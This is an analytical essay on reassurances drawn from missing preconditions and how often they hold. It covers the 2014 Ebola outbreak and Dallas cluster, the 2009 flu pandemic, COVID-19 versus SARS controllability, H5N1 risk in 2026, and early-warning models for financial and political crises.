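By 1 April 2014 Guinea had 122 suspected and confirmed Ebola cases, including 80 deaths. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) had just warned that it had never seen cases so widely scattered across a country. When journalists asked whether this was unprecedented, the WHO's spokesman, Gregory Hartl, called the outbreak "relatively small still" and said the biggest had passed 400 cases, according to IOL's *WHO downplays Ebola outbreak*. VOA also quotes him as saying that "this fits the pattern of all previous Ebola outbreaks".

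He had the history right. The largest earlier outbreak, around Gulu in Uganda in 2000, had 425 cases and 224 deaths, according to Spengler, Ervin and colleagues in *Perspectives on West Africa Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak, 2013–2016* (2016). In his August 2014 article *Ebola*, Anthony Fauci counted more than 20 outbreaks since 1976, with fewer than 1,600 deaths among them.

Hartl did not predict that the outbreak would stay small, and the WHO was trying to calm a panic. But past outbreaks were less reassuring than they seemed. If twenty past outbreaks and the next one all come from the same distribution, the next has a 1 in 21 chance of being the largest. By April, though, Guinea's outbreak had already killed 80 people, more than the average for earlier outbreaks, and was still spreading. The right comparison was with the few earlier outbreaks that had killed at least that many. If there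 had been six of those, the chance that Guinea's would become the largest was 1 in 7.

Past outbreaks also put no limit on how large a new one could be. Because infections multiply, Guinea's 122 cases were less than two doublings from the historical maximum of 425. Cases in Liberia doubled every 15 to 20 days later that summer, and at that rate Guinea would have reached the maximum in about a month.

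Other WHO officials were more careful. On 8 April Keiji Fukuda said that other outbreaks had had more cases but that this one was remarkable for the area it covered (Diallo, 2014, *Officials say Ebola outbreak could last months*). Then the outbreak seemed to fade. The WHO reported later that month, in an update carried by Infection Control Today, that the situation in Guinea had "improved significantly". Four affected places had gone 24 to 31 days without a new case.

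But by 23 March, infected people had already crossed undetected into Liberia and Sierra Leone. The WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died, according to the Associated Press' *Panel calls for change at WHO after slow response to Ebola*. By 27 March 2016 there had been 28,646 cases, 67 times as many as in Gulu, and 11,323 deaths.

### Why earlier outbreaks had stayed small

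An outbreak grows as long as each patient infects more than one other person on average. In every earlier Ebola outbreak, responders had brought that number below one before cases exceeded a few hundred. The figure of 425 therefore reflected how quickly people had stopped the virus where it had appeared, and was weak evidence of how far it could spread elsewhere.

WHO's *Factors that contributed to undetected spread of the Ebola virus* (2015) explains how earlier outbreaks had been contained. Most were in remote rural parts of equatorial Africa. Cases clustered in a few places, so responders could send in enough people and supplies to end an outbreak within three months. Doctors there knew to suspect Ebola, and laboratories could test for it. Much of the early spread happened inside hospitals, where better infection control could stop it.

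Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had never had an Ebola outbreak. Officials in Guinea and their foreign partners took nearly three months to identify the virus, whose first symptoms look like malaria. Civil war and unrest had wrecked health services in the region, leaving one or two doctors for every 100,000 people. According to the WHO, people in the region were about seven times as mobile as people elsewhere. They crossed borders easily, but the teams tracing their contacts did not. Many of the sick travelled home to die, and mourners washed the bodies, which carry a great deal of virus. Guinea's health ministry linked 60% of the country's cases to traditional burials and funerals.

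The virus also spread within cities, including all three capitals. Hartl had said in April that cases in a capital were nothing new, citing Libreville, Gabon, in the 1990s. He was right about that too, and Spengler and colleagues list several other cities. But the Libreville patient had caught Ebola elsewhere and come to the city for treatment. In West Africa, infected people repeatedly brought the virus into cities, where many residents caught it.

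Some scientists at first suspected that the virus had changed, but later genetic studies found that it was mutating at about the usual rate. Spengler and colleagues attribute the size of the outbreak to conditions outside the virus. MSF had stressed two of these in April: the outbreak had reached several places at once, and one of them was a city of about two million. According to an internal WHO draft from October 2014, described in The Independent's *Ebola outbreak*, staff had failed to see that the usual containment methods would not work in the region.

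A very large Ebola outbreak turned out to be possible even in a country with long experience of the disease. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had its 17th recorded outbreak in 2026, and Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak world's second-largest, deadliest in country's history* (2026) reported in August that it was already the second largest anywhere. By November it had passed 11,000 cases and 5,000 deaths, and conflict, strikes and mistrust were hampering the response (Euronews' *Deadliest Ebola outbreak in Congo's history reaches 11,000 cases* (2026)). These problems took the place of inexperience, because they too can stop responders from finding and isolating patients.

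### The American assurance

On 31 July 2014 Tom Frieden, director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told reporters he was confident that Ebola would not spread significantly in the United States even if a patient arrived. He based this mainly on how the virus spreads (CDC, 2014). It passes through close contact with people who are visibly ill or have died, and health workers can stop it by isolating patients and checking their contacts for 21 days. He said any American hospital with an intensive care unit could isolate a patient.

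Fauci, who ran the American government's infectious disease institute, told PRI (2014) the same day that the African outbreak was "solely" the result of being unable to isolate patients with proper equipment. His August article listed more causes, including porous borders, a shortage of health workers, the washing of corpses and distrust of officials. He thought an infected traveller would probably reach a rich country, but that containment there "should be readily achievable".

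This was also an argument from missing preconditions, but it could give a limit on the size of an outbreak. Let R be the average number of people each patient infects. If R is below one, a single imported case leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases, counting the first. That is two cases if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. Isolation, protective equipment, contact tracing and safe burial all reduce R. So someone with good reason to expect R to stay well below one can forecast a small outbreak, even in a country that has never had an outbreak before.

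Before the first patient fell ill in the United States, travellers had already brought Ebola to Nigeria and Senegal, providing two useful tests of containment. Frieden described both at a CDC briefing on 30 September 2014. In Lagos, Nigeria, a hospital treated one traveller without infection control, and 19 other people became infected. Health workers then monitored nearly 900 contacts and appeared to have stopped the outbreak. In Senegal, they monitored more than 60 contacts of one imported patient, and none became ill.

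At the same briefing Frieden also made a weaker argument. He said that five patients with other very dangerous viruses had entered American hospitals over the previous decade and none had infected staff, even though doctors had not diagnosed them properly at first. By Laplace's rule, five such cases without an infection still leave about a one in seven chance that the next patient will infect staff. Two nurses later caught Ebola from the patient whose diagnosis Frieden was announcing.

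### Dallas

Thomas Eric Duncan arrived in Texas from Liberia on 20 September. *Ebola Virus Disease Cluster in the United States* (Chevalier, Chung and colleagues, 2014) describes what followed. Duncan went to a Dallas emergency department with a fever on 25 September, and staff treated him for possible sinusitis and sent him home. He returned by ambulance three days later, and staff isolated him. Tests confirmed Ebola on 30 September, and he died on 8 October. The hospital's epidemiologist said at the CDC briefing that the hospital had met to plan for such a patient only a week before Duncan came in.

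Two nurses who had cared for him, Nina Pham and Amber Vinson, then developed Ebola. Both had worn protective equipment and reported no accident with it. Vinson had travelled to Ohio before her diagnosis. Both recovered, according to Healio's *Ebola in US triggers travel screening, advanced protocols for HCWs* (2014).

Health workers monitored 177 contacts of the three patients for 21 days. Twelve developed possible symptoms, but none had Ebola. Seventeen of the contacts had been with Duncan outside the hospital while he was ill, and ten had ridden in the ambulance before it was fully cleaned. None of them caught the virus, which fits Frieden's earlier statement that patients carry little virus at first and become more infectious as they get sicker. The nurses were in the most danger because they cared for Duncan at his sickest.

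| Condition for spread | West Africa | Dallas |
|---|---|---|
| Patients not isolated | Severe shortage of treatment beds | Duncan was at home for three days after his first hospital visit |
| Carers without effective protection | Equipment and staff were scarce | Nurses wore equipment, but two caught Ebola |
| Contacts not followed | Too many cases, and tracing stopped at borders | Health workers monitored all 177 |
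| Unsafe burials | Linked to 60% of Guinea's cases | Investigators made a plan for handling remains safely |

The first two conditions were therefore present in Dallas for a time, although officials had said that American hospitals could prevent them. In July another CDC official had said that standard nursing precautions were adequate to protect American health workers (MDedge, *CDC*). Either the precautions were inadequate or hospitals could not be relied on to carry them out. On 20 October the CDC issued stricter guidance, with step-by-step instructions for putting on and taking off protective equipment (West Virginia DHHR).

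The broader assurance held despite these failures because it did not depend on every hospital getting everything right. Duncan infected two nurses, and the outbreak would have grown if each of them had also infected two people. But health workers were looking for further cases by then, and the nurses infected nobody.

One cluster that ended after three cases is limited evidence, and Duncan might have infected more people during his three days at home. Lagos is a harder test, because infection control failed there too and Nigeria is not a rich country. Liberia and Sierra Leone also began with imported cases, but nobody detected those. The comparison suggests that finding patients quickly matters more than national wealth, though Nigeria had the advantage that its first case arrived in July, when the whole region already knew about the outbreak.

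Contact tracing stops an outbreak only while people keep doing it. The American assurance was therefore partly a prediction about how hospitals and health departments would behave, and reassurance can change that behaviour. The WHO found some evidence of this in Liberia, where staff became less strict about protecting themselves as cases declined and the danger seemed smaller. Frieden's agency had reduced this risk by sending an alert to American health workers three days before his July briefing, but the Dallas hospital still missed the case at first.

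### The projection of 1.4 million cases

In September 2014 the CDC published an estimate of Ebola cases that was far too high if read as a forecast. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues calculated that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 without further intervention or changes in behaviour. They thought the true number of cases might be 2.5 times the reported number, which raised the estimate to 1.4 million.

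The projection was mostly repeated doubling, starting from about 8,000 cases expected by the end of September. Doubling every 20 days turns 8,000 into about 390,000 by 20 January, and cases in Liberia were doubling faster than that.

emptywheel (2015), a blog citing WHO reports, put the actual count at about 21,000 on 11 January. That is about 4% of the 550,000. The 1.4 million is not a fair comparison, since it includes unreported cases. Even the final count for the whole epidemic, with Guinea included, was only about a twentieth of 550,000.

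The model had been accurate over short periods, with estimates for mid-September within 9% of the reported cases in both countries. The assumption that nobody would do more to control the epidemic proved wrong. Meltzer and colleagues had also modelled a scenario in which about 70% of patients were in treatment units or otherwise safely isolated by late December, and the epidemic would then be almost over by 20 January. They wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as governments carried out the measures they had promised. Camacho, Kucharski and colleagues (2015), in *Temporal Changes in Ebola Transmission in Sierra Leone*, found that cases fell in many areas of the country in December as new treatment beds opened.

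The projection was not a failed forecast, because it assumed no further intervention and that condition never came about. But it may have been too high even on that assumption. Meltzer and colleagues warned that people might change how they cared for the sick or buried the dead, and suggested that projections of about three months might be more appropriate. The WHO describes communities learning, after whole households had died, that it was dangerous to nurse patients at home. Nobody can tell how much such changes would have slowed the epidemic without the new beds.

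An overestimate of this kind probably does less harm than false reassurance if it speeds up the response. In the same model, each 30-day delay in isolating patients roughly tripled the peak number of new cases per day. The WHO declared an emergency more than four months after Hartl's briefing, although Bruce Aylward, who led its Ebola response, could not say whether an earlier declaration would have made a difference.

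## The influenza pandemic of 2009 and COVID-19

Before 2009, many influenza researchers expected the next flu pandemic to begin with a subtype new to almost everyone, probably from birds in Asia. The virus that caused the 2009 pandemic belonged to a subtype already causing seasonal flu. It came from pigs, and doctors first found it in North America.

Influenza A viruses carry two surface proteins, haemagglutinin (H) and neuraminidase (N), which the immune system learns to recognise. *The first influenza pandemic of the 21st century* reports 16 versions of H and nine of N. A subtype is a combination of the two, such as H1N1. Antibodies against one subtype give little or no protection against another.

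The expectation rested mainly on three pandemics: H1N1 in 1918, H2N2 in 1957 and H3N2 in 1968. Each virus had an H protein that most people had never encountered. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* (2006), the virologist Edwin Kilbourne called a major change in H the apparent "minimum requirement" for a pandemic. In *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2024) gives China or Hong Kong as the probable origin of the 1957 and 1968 pandemics. H5N1 bird flu was also killing people in Asia, so it was natural to watch the birds there.

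Laplace's rule gives a one in five chance that the next pandemic will lack a trait shared by three past pandemics. Kilbourne also described exceptions. In 1947 an H1N1 virus caused disease around the world after accumulating many mutations. In 1977 an H1N1 virus that had vanished two decades earlier returned and infected people too young to have been exposed to it before.

### What failed in 2009 and what held

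Doctors in the United States and Mexico found the new H1N1 virus in April 2009, and the WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June. *Predicting the Antigenic Structure of the Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 Influenza Virus Hemagglutinin* traces the virus to a mixture of pig viruses from North America and Europe. The expectation was therefore wrong about the subtype, the animal and the continent.

The prediction that most people would have little immunity was correct. The H proteins of the pig virus and of seasonal H1N1 probably had a common ancestor about ninety years earlier, and the human line had since changed a great deal while the pig line had changed slowly. *The Role of Genomics in Tracking the Evolution of Influenza A Virus* explains that viruses of one subtype can differ this much after long evolution in separate hosts, and that immunity to one may offer very little protection against the other. Older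 people were a partial exception, because the pig virus still resembled the H1N1 strains of their youth.

So "a new subtype" was a stand-in for the condition that mattered, low immunity. The subtype is much easier to check, since a laboratory can identify it from one sample, while measuring immunity means testing blood from many people. In 1918, 1957 and 1968, a new subtype and low immunity had occurred together. Anyone who checked only the subtype in April 2009 would have seen H1N1 and been falsely reassured.

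Low immunity alone doesn't cause a pandemic either, because the virus must also spread well between people. A pig H1N1 virus infected soldiers at an American base in 1976 but disappeared within weeks.

The mistaken expectation probably did little harm. The 2009 virus killed an estimated 284,000 people worldwide, far fewer than the million or more who died in each of the pandemics of 1957 and 1968. In the UK, according to Hallett, the virus did less harm than a typical flu season. Governments also already had plans for a flu pandemic.

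### Why health workers could stop SARS

SARS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, emerged in China in late 2002. It infected about 8,100 people in many countries and killed almost one in ten of them. Health workers stopped it within months, without a vaccine, mainly by finding and isolating patients. As with Ebola, this worked because patients spread the virus mostly after falling ill. Virus levels in patients peaked five to ten days after symptoms began, which left time to isolate them.

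Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, turned this into a general test. It uses two quantities:

- R0, the average number of people each patient infects when nobody is immune and nobody intervenes
- θ (theta), the share of those infections that happen before the patient has symptoms, or from people who never have any

Suppose health workers isolate every patient the moment symptoms appear. Each patient has already infected R0 × θ people by then. If that number is below one, the outbreak dies out, so isolation alone can succeed only when θ is less than 1/R0. If workers isolate only a fraction ε of patients, each patient infects on average:

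R0 × (1 − ε + εθ)

For SARS, Fraser and colleagues put θ below 11%, using assumptions chosen to make it as high as was plausible. With an R0 of 3, perfect isolation would cut the average number of people each patient infected from 3 to 0.33. Even if workers missed a quarter of patients, the average would be just under 1. For pandemic influenza, they estimated θ at 30% to 50% and predicted that the disease would be very hard to control even with 90% of patients isolated and their contacts traced.

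Slow isolation also raises θ in the model. If a patient spends two days at home with a fever before going to hospital, transmission during those days is treated as if it had happened before symptoms began.

This reasoning was not specific to coronaviruses. SARS was controllable because its θ was low, and another coronavirus might have a θ like that of influenza. Fraser and colleagues recommended measuring θ early in any new outbreak, and thought that tracing the contacts of the first few hundred patients could provide an estimate.

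### "No clear evidence" in January 2020

Chinese authorities reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. By 5 January there were 59 cases. According to HPSC's *Pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan city, China*, a notice from Ireland's disease surveillance agency, the authorities said they could not document any transmission between people. On 12 January, WHO's *Novel Coronavirus* (2020) repeated information from China's health commission, reporting no infections among health workers and "no clear evidence of human to human transmission". It linked the outbreak to a seafood market that had closed on 1 January.

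That was a statement about what investigators had found. It would have been evidence that the virus did not spread between people only if investigators would probably have found such spread had it existed. Suppose someone initially thought there was a 50% chance that the virus could spread this way. If the investigation had a 90% chance of detecting spread, finding none should lower that estimate to about 9%. If it had only a 20% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 44%.

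There were reasons to think the investigation would miss many infections. Doctors had noticed the outbreak through cases of pneumonia, but most infections turned out to be milder, so an infected relative might have had only a cough. The market had been shut for 11 days, and symptoms take about five days on average to appear, so there had been little time for a chain of infections to become visible.

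The authorities were also monitoring 763 close contacts, according to Science Chronicle (2020). If each contact had run only a 2% risk of infection, testing all of them after the incubation period should have found about 15 infections, so finding none would have been very reassuring. But monitoring had not yet reached that stage, and the WHO said that not enough was known to draw firm conclusions about transmission.

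WHO was less reassuring two days later. Its *Archived* timeline of the pandemic records that on 14 January its technical lead said there might have been limited human-to-human transmission among the 41 confirmed cases, mainly within families, and that this would not be surprising given experience with SARS and other respiratory diseases. By 22 January a WHO mission had evidence of human-to-human transmission in Wuhan.

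The next day an emergency committee discussed an early estimate of R0 between 1.4 and 2.5. According to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020), the extent of transmission was still unclear and several members thought it too early to declare an international emergency. WHO declared one a week later.

Around then the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that transmission in China seemed for now to be limited to families and to health workers caring for patients. This resembled SARS, which had spread heavily in hospitals. But investigators check families and hospital staff first, so they are likely to find that pattern early on whatever the disease. Tedros also noted that there was no evidence of human transmission outside China, "but that doesn't mean it wouldn't happen" (quoted in Scoop's *Coronavirus*).

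Comparing COVID-19 with SARS was useful at first, because it led the WHO's technical lead to expect human-to-human transmission before anyone had confirmed it. But the comparison was a poor guide to when patients become infectious.

### How much COVID-19 spread before symptoms

In *Role of presymptomatic transmission of COVID-19*, Zhang, Muscatello and colleagues (2020) used contact tracing from Beijing in January and February 2020. Of 100 people who caught the virus from a known patient, at least 15 caught it before that patient had symptoms. The earliest such contact came five days before the patient's symptoms began.

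Other estimates are higher. *Pathogenesis, Symptomatology, and Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 through Analysis of Viral Genomics* reports one of 44%, with a range of 30% to 57%. Xi He and colleagues published the original study in April 2020 and a correction that August. The correction moved the earliest infectious contacts from about two days before symptoms to about twelve days before, though transmission that early was very rare. The central estimate did not change.

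The share of transmission that happens before symptoms, θ, depends on how quickly patients are isolated as well as on the virus. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* points out that isolating sick people prevents infections after symptoms begin, which raises the share that happen before. Estimates from places that were isolating patients quickly may therefore overstate the initial θ.

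The table gives the average number of people each patient would infect, calculated with the formula from Fraser and colleagues, using an R0 of 3 for SARS and 2.5 for COVID-19.

| Patients isolated when symptoms begin | SARS, θ = 11% | COVID-19, θ = 15% | COVID-19, θ = 44% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.59 | 1.24 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.45 |

If 15% of transmission happens before symptoms, the minimum estimate from Beijing, COVID-19 looks about as controllable as SARS. If 44% does, the outbreak keeps growing even if health workers isolate every patient as soon as symptoms appear, so they also have to find infected contacts before those people feel ill. In January 2020 nobody knew which figure was right, and the difference between them mattered more than whether the virus was a coronavirus.

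Contact tracing is slower in practice than the formula assumes. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* describes a study in which tracing and isolation stopped an outbreak with an R0 above 2.5 when less than 1% of transmission occurred before symptoms.

### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

The British government had written the SARS comparison into its planning. Its 2019 risk assessment included two "reasonable worst-case scenarios" for infectious disease:

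| Scenario | Deaths | Casualties | Assumption about control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic | 820,000 | 32.8 million | No allowance for countermeasures |
| Another emerging disease | 200 | 2,000 | Basic contact tracing would control it |

The planners had based the second scenario on SARS alone. COVID-19 killed more than 225,000 people in the UK, over a thousand times as many as that scenario allowed for. Hallett concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" and that relying on SARS alone was a significant error. That reliance implied to officials that any new disease other than influenza would not spread well enough to become a pandemic.

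In 2013 the expert advisory committee behind the scenario said that an outbreak like SARS was likely, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. Planners used the scenario's numbers without this warning. Hallett also found no sign of the national SARS plan that successive risk assessments had said existed.

The record behind the assumption was very short. Only two severe coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had emerged in people, and neither had caused a pandemic. From that record, Laplace's rule gives a one in four chance that the next one would cause a pandemic. Hallett lists a coronavirus as a possible cause of the "Russian flu" of 1889, so there may have been an earlier coronavirus pandemic. Jimmy Whitworth, an expert witness on disease surveillance, told the inquiry that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020.

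The planners had a better case for putting influenza first. It had caused three pandemics in the twentieth century, and officials used that record to estimate a 3% chance of one in any year. Hallett agrees that influenza was and remains the largest predictable threat from disease. Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit responsible for the risk assessments, told the inquiry that it had too few staff to work through many scenarios. Even Whitworth, in a joint statement with another expert witness, Charlotte Hammer, said that nobody could reasonably have expected the UK to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale.

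Planners had considered an influenza pandemic that would kill more people than COVID-19 did, and influenza also spreads before symptoms appear. But they planned mainly to cope with the illness and deaths, and gave little thought to preventing them. They assumed that contact tracing would work only for a small outbreak, so they did not build a tracing system for a large one. Hallett thinks better preparation might have avoided some of the harm, but cannot say how much.

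### H5N1 bird flu in late 2026

Health agencies now argue from missing preconditions when they assess H5N1. The United States recorded 76 human cases of H5 bird flu between April 2024 and late November 2026, according to a European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) assessment reproduced in Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026). Most patients had worked with infected dairy cattle or poultry. Five of the cases came in October and November 2026, and one of those patients died. CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026) nevertheless rates the risk to the public as low and reports no known person-to-person spread in the United States.

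The condition missing for H5N1 is efficient airborne transmission between people. In May 2026, the international agencies for food, human health and animal health judged that current H5N1 viruses would need further genetic changes to spread efficiently this way (FAO/WHO/WOAH, 2026). Low immunity, the condition that held in 2009, is already present. The agencies expect people to have almost no immunity to the H5 protein, though many have some immunity to N1, which may or may not protect them.

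The reassurance is strong in one respect, because a pandemic requires spread between people. *Estimates of epidemiological parameters for H5N1 influenza in humans* estimates that each patient in a 2003 outbreak of H7N7, a related bird flu, infected about 0.04 other people on average, and gives a similar estimate for the recent American cases. At that rate, 100 people infected by animals would lead to about four further cases.

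Agencies check in several ways whether the condition is still absent:

- Countries must tell the WHO within 24 hours when a laboratory confirms a human case of a new subtype.
- Health workers follow patients' contacts and look for further infections.
- Laboratories read the genes of virus samples and look for mutations that help the virus infect mammals. They have found some, mainly in the proteins that copy the virus.
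- Researchers infect ferrets and see whether the virus reaches other ferrets through the air. With recent H5N1 viruses it generally has not done so efficiently.

The ferret experiments and the contact investigations are evidence that the condition is absent, because they could have detected airborne spread. Routine monitoring of the general population is much weaker evidence. Avian Flu Diary's *IJID Review Article* (2026) quotes a 2024 ECDC warning that such monitoring systems are "not sufficiently sensitive" to detect a newly emerging virus. Laboratories also take about seven months on average to share H5N1 gene sequences.

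Three of the American patients had no known contact with animals. *H5N1 avian influenza case reported in China, in man entering from Vietnam* (Herriman, 2026) describes another patient with no known exposure, who tested positive at the border in November but negative later. Two members of his household also tested negative, so his case is at most weak evidence of transmission between people.

Even a long record without a pandemic is limited evidence that the risk is low. Countries had reported 1,005 human H5N1 infections from 2003 to early October 2026, and none had started a pandemic. From this count alone, Laplace's rule would still give about a 9% chance that one of the next hundred reported infections would start a pandemic. The case for a low risk therefore depends heavily on the biology, including the ferret experiments.

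The argument also depends on the virus staying much as it is. Mutations could supply the missing ability, and so could reassortment, in which two flu viruses infect the same cell and exchange genes. Experts quoted in *Bird flu outbreak raises pandemic concerns as virus spreads across US farms* (Gray, 2026) worry that this could happen while bird flu and seasonal flu are circulating together. The viruses behind the 2009 pandemic had exchanged genes this way in pigs.

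If H5N1 did start to spread efficiently, there would be little time to act. Fraser and colleagues give an approximate formula for how long cases take to double:

0.69 × Tg / (R0 − 1)

Tg is the average time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes, about three days for influenza. With an R0 of 1.5, cases would double about every four days, and 100 infections would become a million in about eight weeks. With an R0 of 2, the same growth would take about four weeks. These figures assume that nobody intervenes, but isolation would be much less effective than it was against SARS because so much influenza spreads before symptoms appear.

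A sequence shared seven months late would be useless as a warning on that timescale. The agencies acknowledge their assessment "may change rapidly", and the WHO keeps candidate vaccine viruses up to date so that manufacturers can start sooner. But existing supplies are small. Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Assessment* (2026) reports that a 2024 European Union contract covered 665,000 doses of H5 vaccine, enough for about 330,000 people, with an option to buy 40 million more. Vaccinating the EU's whole population would take nearly 900 million doses.

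## How often the reassurance has been right

Governments often hold inquiries after catastrophes, but they rarely investigate why one didn't happen. Israel appointed the Agranat Commission after the 1973 war, and Britain held a public inquiry into COVID-19. The best-documented cases are therefore mostly ones in which the reassurance was wrong, so they cannot show how often people who relied on a missing precondition were right.

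The distortion can be very large. Suppose analysts offer this kind of reassurance 1,000 times and a catastrophe follows in 20 cases. Historians write about all 20 failures but only five of the 980 successes. Anyone who read those histories would find a failure rate of 80% (20 of 25 cases), when the true rate is 2%.

Counting every quiet year as a success would also mislead, since most years are quiet whether or not the precondition is present. A fair test has to count catastrophes and quiet periods, with and without the precondition. Researchers have done this for financial crises and, less completely, for political upheavals.

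### Credit booms and financial crises

The most useful record comes from Greenwood and colleagues' study of 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. They looked for household booms, like the American one before 2007, and business booms, in which business debt and share prices both rise unusually fast over three years. After a boom of either kind, the chance of a financial crisis within three years was about 40%, compared with about 7% in normal times.

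The absence of a boom is less reassuring than those two figures make it look. The 7% figure applies only to "normal times", when neither debt nor prices were growing unusually fast, so an analyst who has checked only for a boom can't use it. When household debt growth was in the top fifth of the sample but house price growth was in the bottom third, the country did not have a household boom, yet a crisis began within three years in 28% of those cases.

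Counting the crises directly gives a better measure. Of the 50 crises in the data, 32 began within three years of a boom and 18 did not, so the miss rate was 36%. No crisis began in another 1,231 country-years (one country in one year), and 969 of those had no boom in the previous three years. A crisis therefore began in 18 of the 987 country-years without a recent boom, or 1.8%, compared with 3.9% of all country-years.

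The absence of a boom more than halved the risk of a crisis, and analysts could have used this reassurance about three quarters of the time. That is a good result for an argument from missing preconditions, although more than a third of crises occurred without a boom.

The result depends heavily on which precondition the analyst checks. The table applies the same calculation to five definitions of the precondition. The number of crises varies because household data are missing for some countries and years.

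| Precondition | Crises that came without it | Yearly chance of a crisis when it was absent | Yearly chance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household and business booms together | 37 of 44 | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| Business boom | 30 of 50 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Household boom | 23 of 44 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Either kind of boom | 18 of 50 | 1.8% | 3.9% |
| Either kind, loosely defined | 9 of 50 | 1.7% | 3.9% |

When two booms happened at once, a crisis followed within three years 79% of the time, which makes them the best warning sign in the table. But they are so rare that their absence is almost no reassurance.

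The loose definition of a boom requires debt growth only in the top 40% and price growth only in the top two thirds. It missed half as many crises as the strict definition, but it also counted many more quiet years as booms, so the risk in years without a boom hardly changed. Analysts could have used the reassurance in only 40% of country-years, compared with 77% under the strict definition.

Seven of the nine crises that the loose definition missed came soon after an earlier crisis. Japan had new crises in 1997 and 2001, for example, and Portugal in 2011 and 2014. Debt and prices are unlikely to be booming in a country that is still recovering from a crash, so the absence of a boom there is a poor guide to the risk of a relapse. Greenwood and colleagues suggest looking for different warning signs in such countries.

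Germany shows another way to be falsely reassured. In 2007 it was not close to a boom of either kind, but about a third of the countries in the sample were having one. When Greenwood and colleagues took those foreign booms into account, they put Germany's risk of a crisis within three years at 37%, and a crisis began there in 2008. A German official who relied only on accurate figures for domestic debt and prices would have missed this risk.

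Hindsight may have inflated these results, since the thresholds for a boom were calculated using data from the whole period. Greenwood and colleagues repeated the test using only the data available up to each year. A business boom then raised the three-year risk by 34 percentage points instead of 38, and a household boom raised it by 24 instead of 30, so hindsight explains only a small part of the pattern. A more serious limitation is that many of the 50 crises belong to the same international episodes, such as that of 2008, so they provide less evidence than 50 independent crises would.

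### Warning systems for currency crises

Models of currency crises offered much weaker reassurance. The best of the pre-1997 models that Berg and Pattillo tested gave an alarm when the estimated risk passed 25%. When it gave no alarm, the chance of a crisis within two years was 24%, barely below the overall rate of 27%. When it gave one, the chance was 37%. The model gave no alarm in 91 of the 122 observations that preceded a crisis (75%). Throughout 1996, its estimates of the risk in Thailand and Indonesia stayed below 17%.

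With the threshold at 50%, the model gave only six alarms, and a crisis followed five of them. But a crisis also followed 26% of the observations without an alarm, which is almost the overall rate. The model's alarms made it look excellent, but the absence of an alarm was little reason to relax.

These percentages are rough. The model makes a new forecast every month, so a single crisis accounts for many observations, and most of the crises were part of one regional panic.

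After that panic, the IMF began running such models itself. GAO's *International Financial Crises* (2003), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that about 80% of the models' alarms were false and that a crisis occurred in about 9% of the cases without an alarm. That 9% should be compared with the overall crisis rate, which depends on how often the alarms went off. If they went off a quarter of the time, the overall rate was about 12%, and the absence of an alarm lowered the chance of a crisis by only about a quarter.

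One of the IMF's models included the measure missing from the earlier ones, short-term foreign debt relative to reserves. The models did reasonably well before Turkey's 2001 crisis but failed to predict Argentina's in 2002.

GAO also examined the IMF's ordinary growth forecasts for 87 emerging economies. The IMF forecast 15 of their 134 recessions between 1991 and 2001. Before 14 major financial crises, it forecast average growth of 4.4%, but the economies shrank by an average of 5.7%.

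Most of the IMF's forecasts of growth came true. Assuming it made a forecast for every country in every year, recessions happened in 14% of cases, and its forecasts of growth were right up to 87% of the time. Predicting growth every time, without looking at any data, would have been right 86% of the time. The IMF objected that GAO had exaggerated the importance of these forecasts and of the warning models in its work, since its staff also used other information.

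*Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005), a later review by IMF economists, was a little more favourable. It looked at models that IMF staff had been tracking since 1999. One long-horizon model did better than guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores. The evidence on a second long-horizon model was unclear, and two short-horizon models from private companies generally did poorly. So a good model could be better than expert opinion, but users needed a track record to tell which model was good.

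Part of the trouble was that the lists of preconditions were incomplete. Leblang and Satyanath (2005), in *Politically Generated Uncertainty and Currency Crises*, added two political conditions to three published economic models: a recent change of government, and a government that did not control the legislature. They reasoned that investors disagree more about how a new government will respond to bad economic news, and that a divided government finds it costlier to defend a currency. The additions improved forecasts of crises not used to fit the models. An analyst working from the original lists could have found every economic sign reassuring and missed a political warning sign.

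### Forecasts of political instability

Political scientists have built similar models for civil wars and collapses of government. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues studied upheavals that began between 1955 and 2003. Their model was more than 80% accurate at distinguishing, two years ahead, countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable. It used four factors: the type of government, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against minorities. According to The Journalist's Resource, the study covered 141 upheavals and found that the type of government mattered most, with democracies split into hostile factions at the greatest risk.

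A low score from a model with 80% accuracy could be very reassuring. Suppose the model flags 80% of the countries that will become unstable and clears 80% of those that won't. With about 150 countries, 141 upheavals in 49 years is roughly 20 per 1,000 country-years. The model would miss four of those 20 and correctly clear 784 of the other 980 country-years. A cleared country would have a risk of about 0.5% a year, a quarter of the overall rate. A flagged country would have a risk of about 7.5%, so most flagged countries would stay stable.

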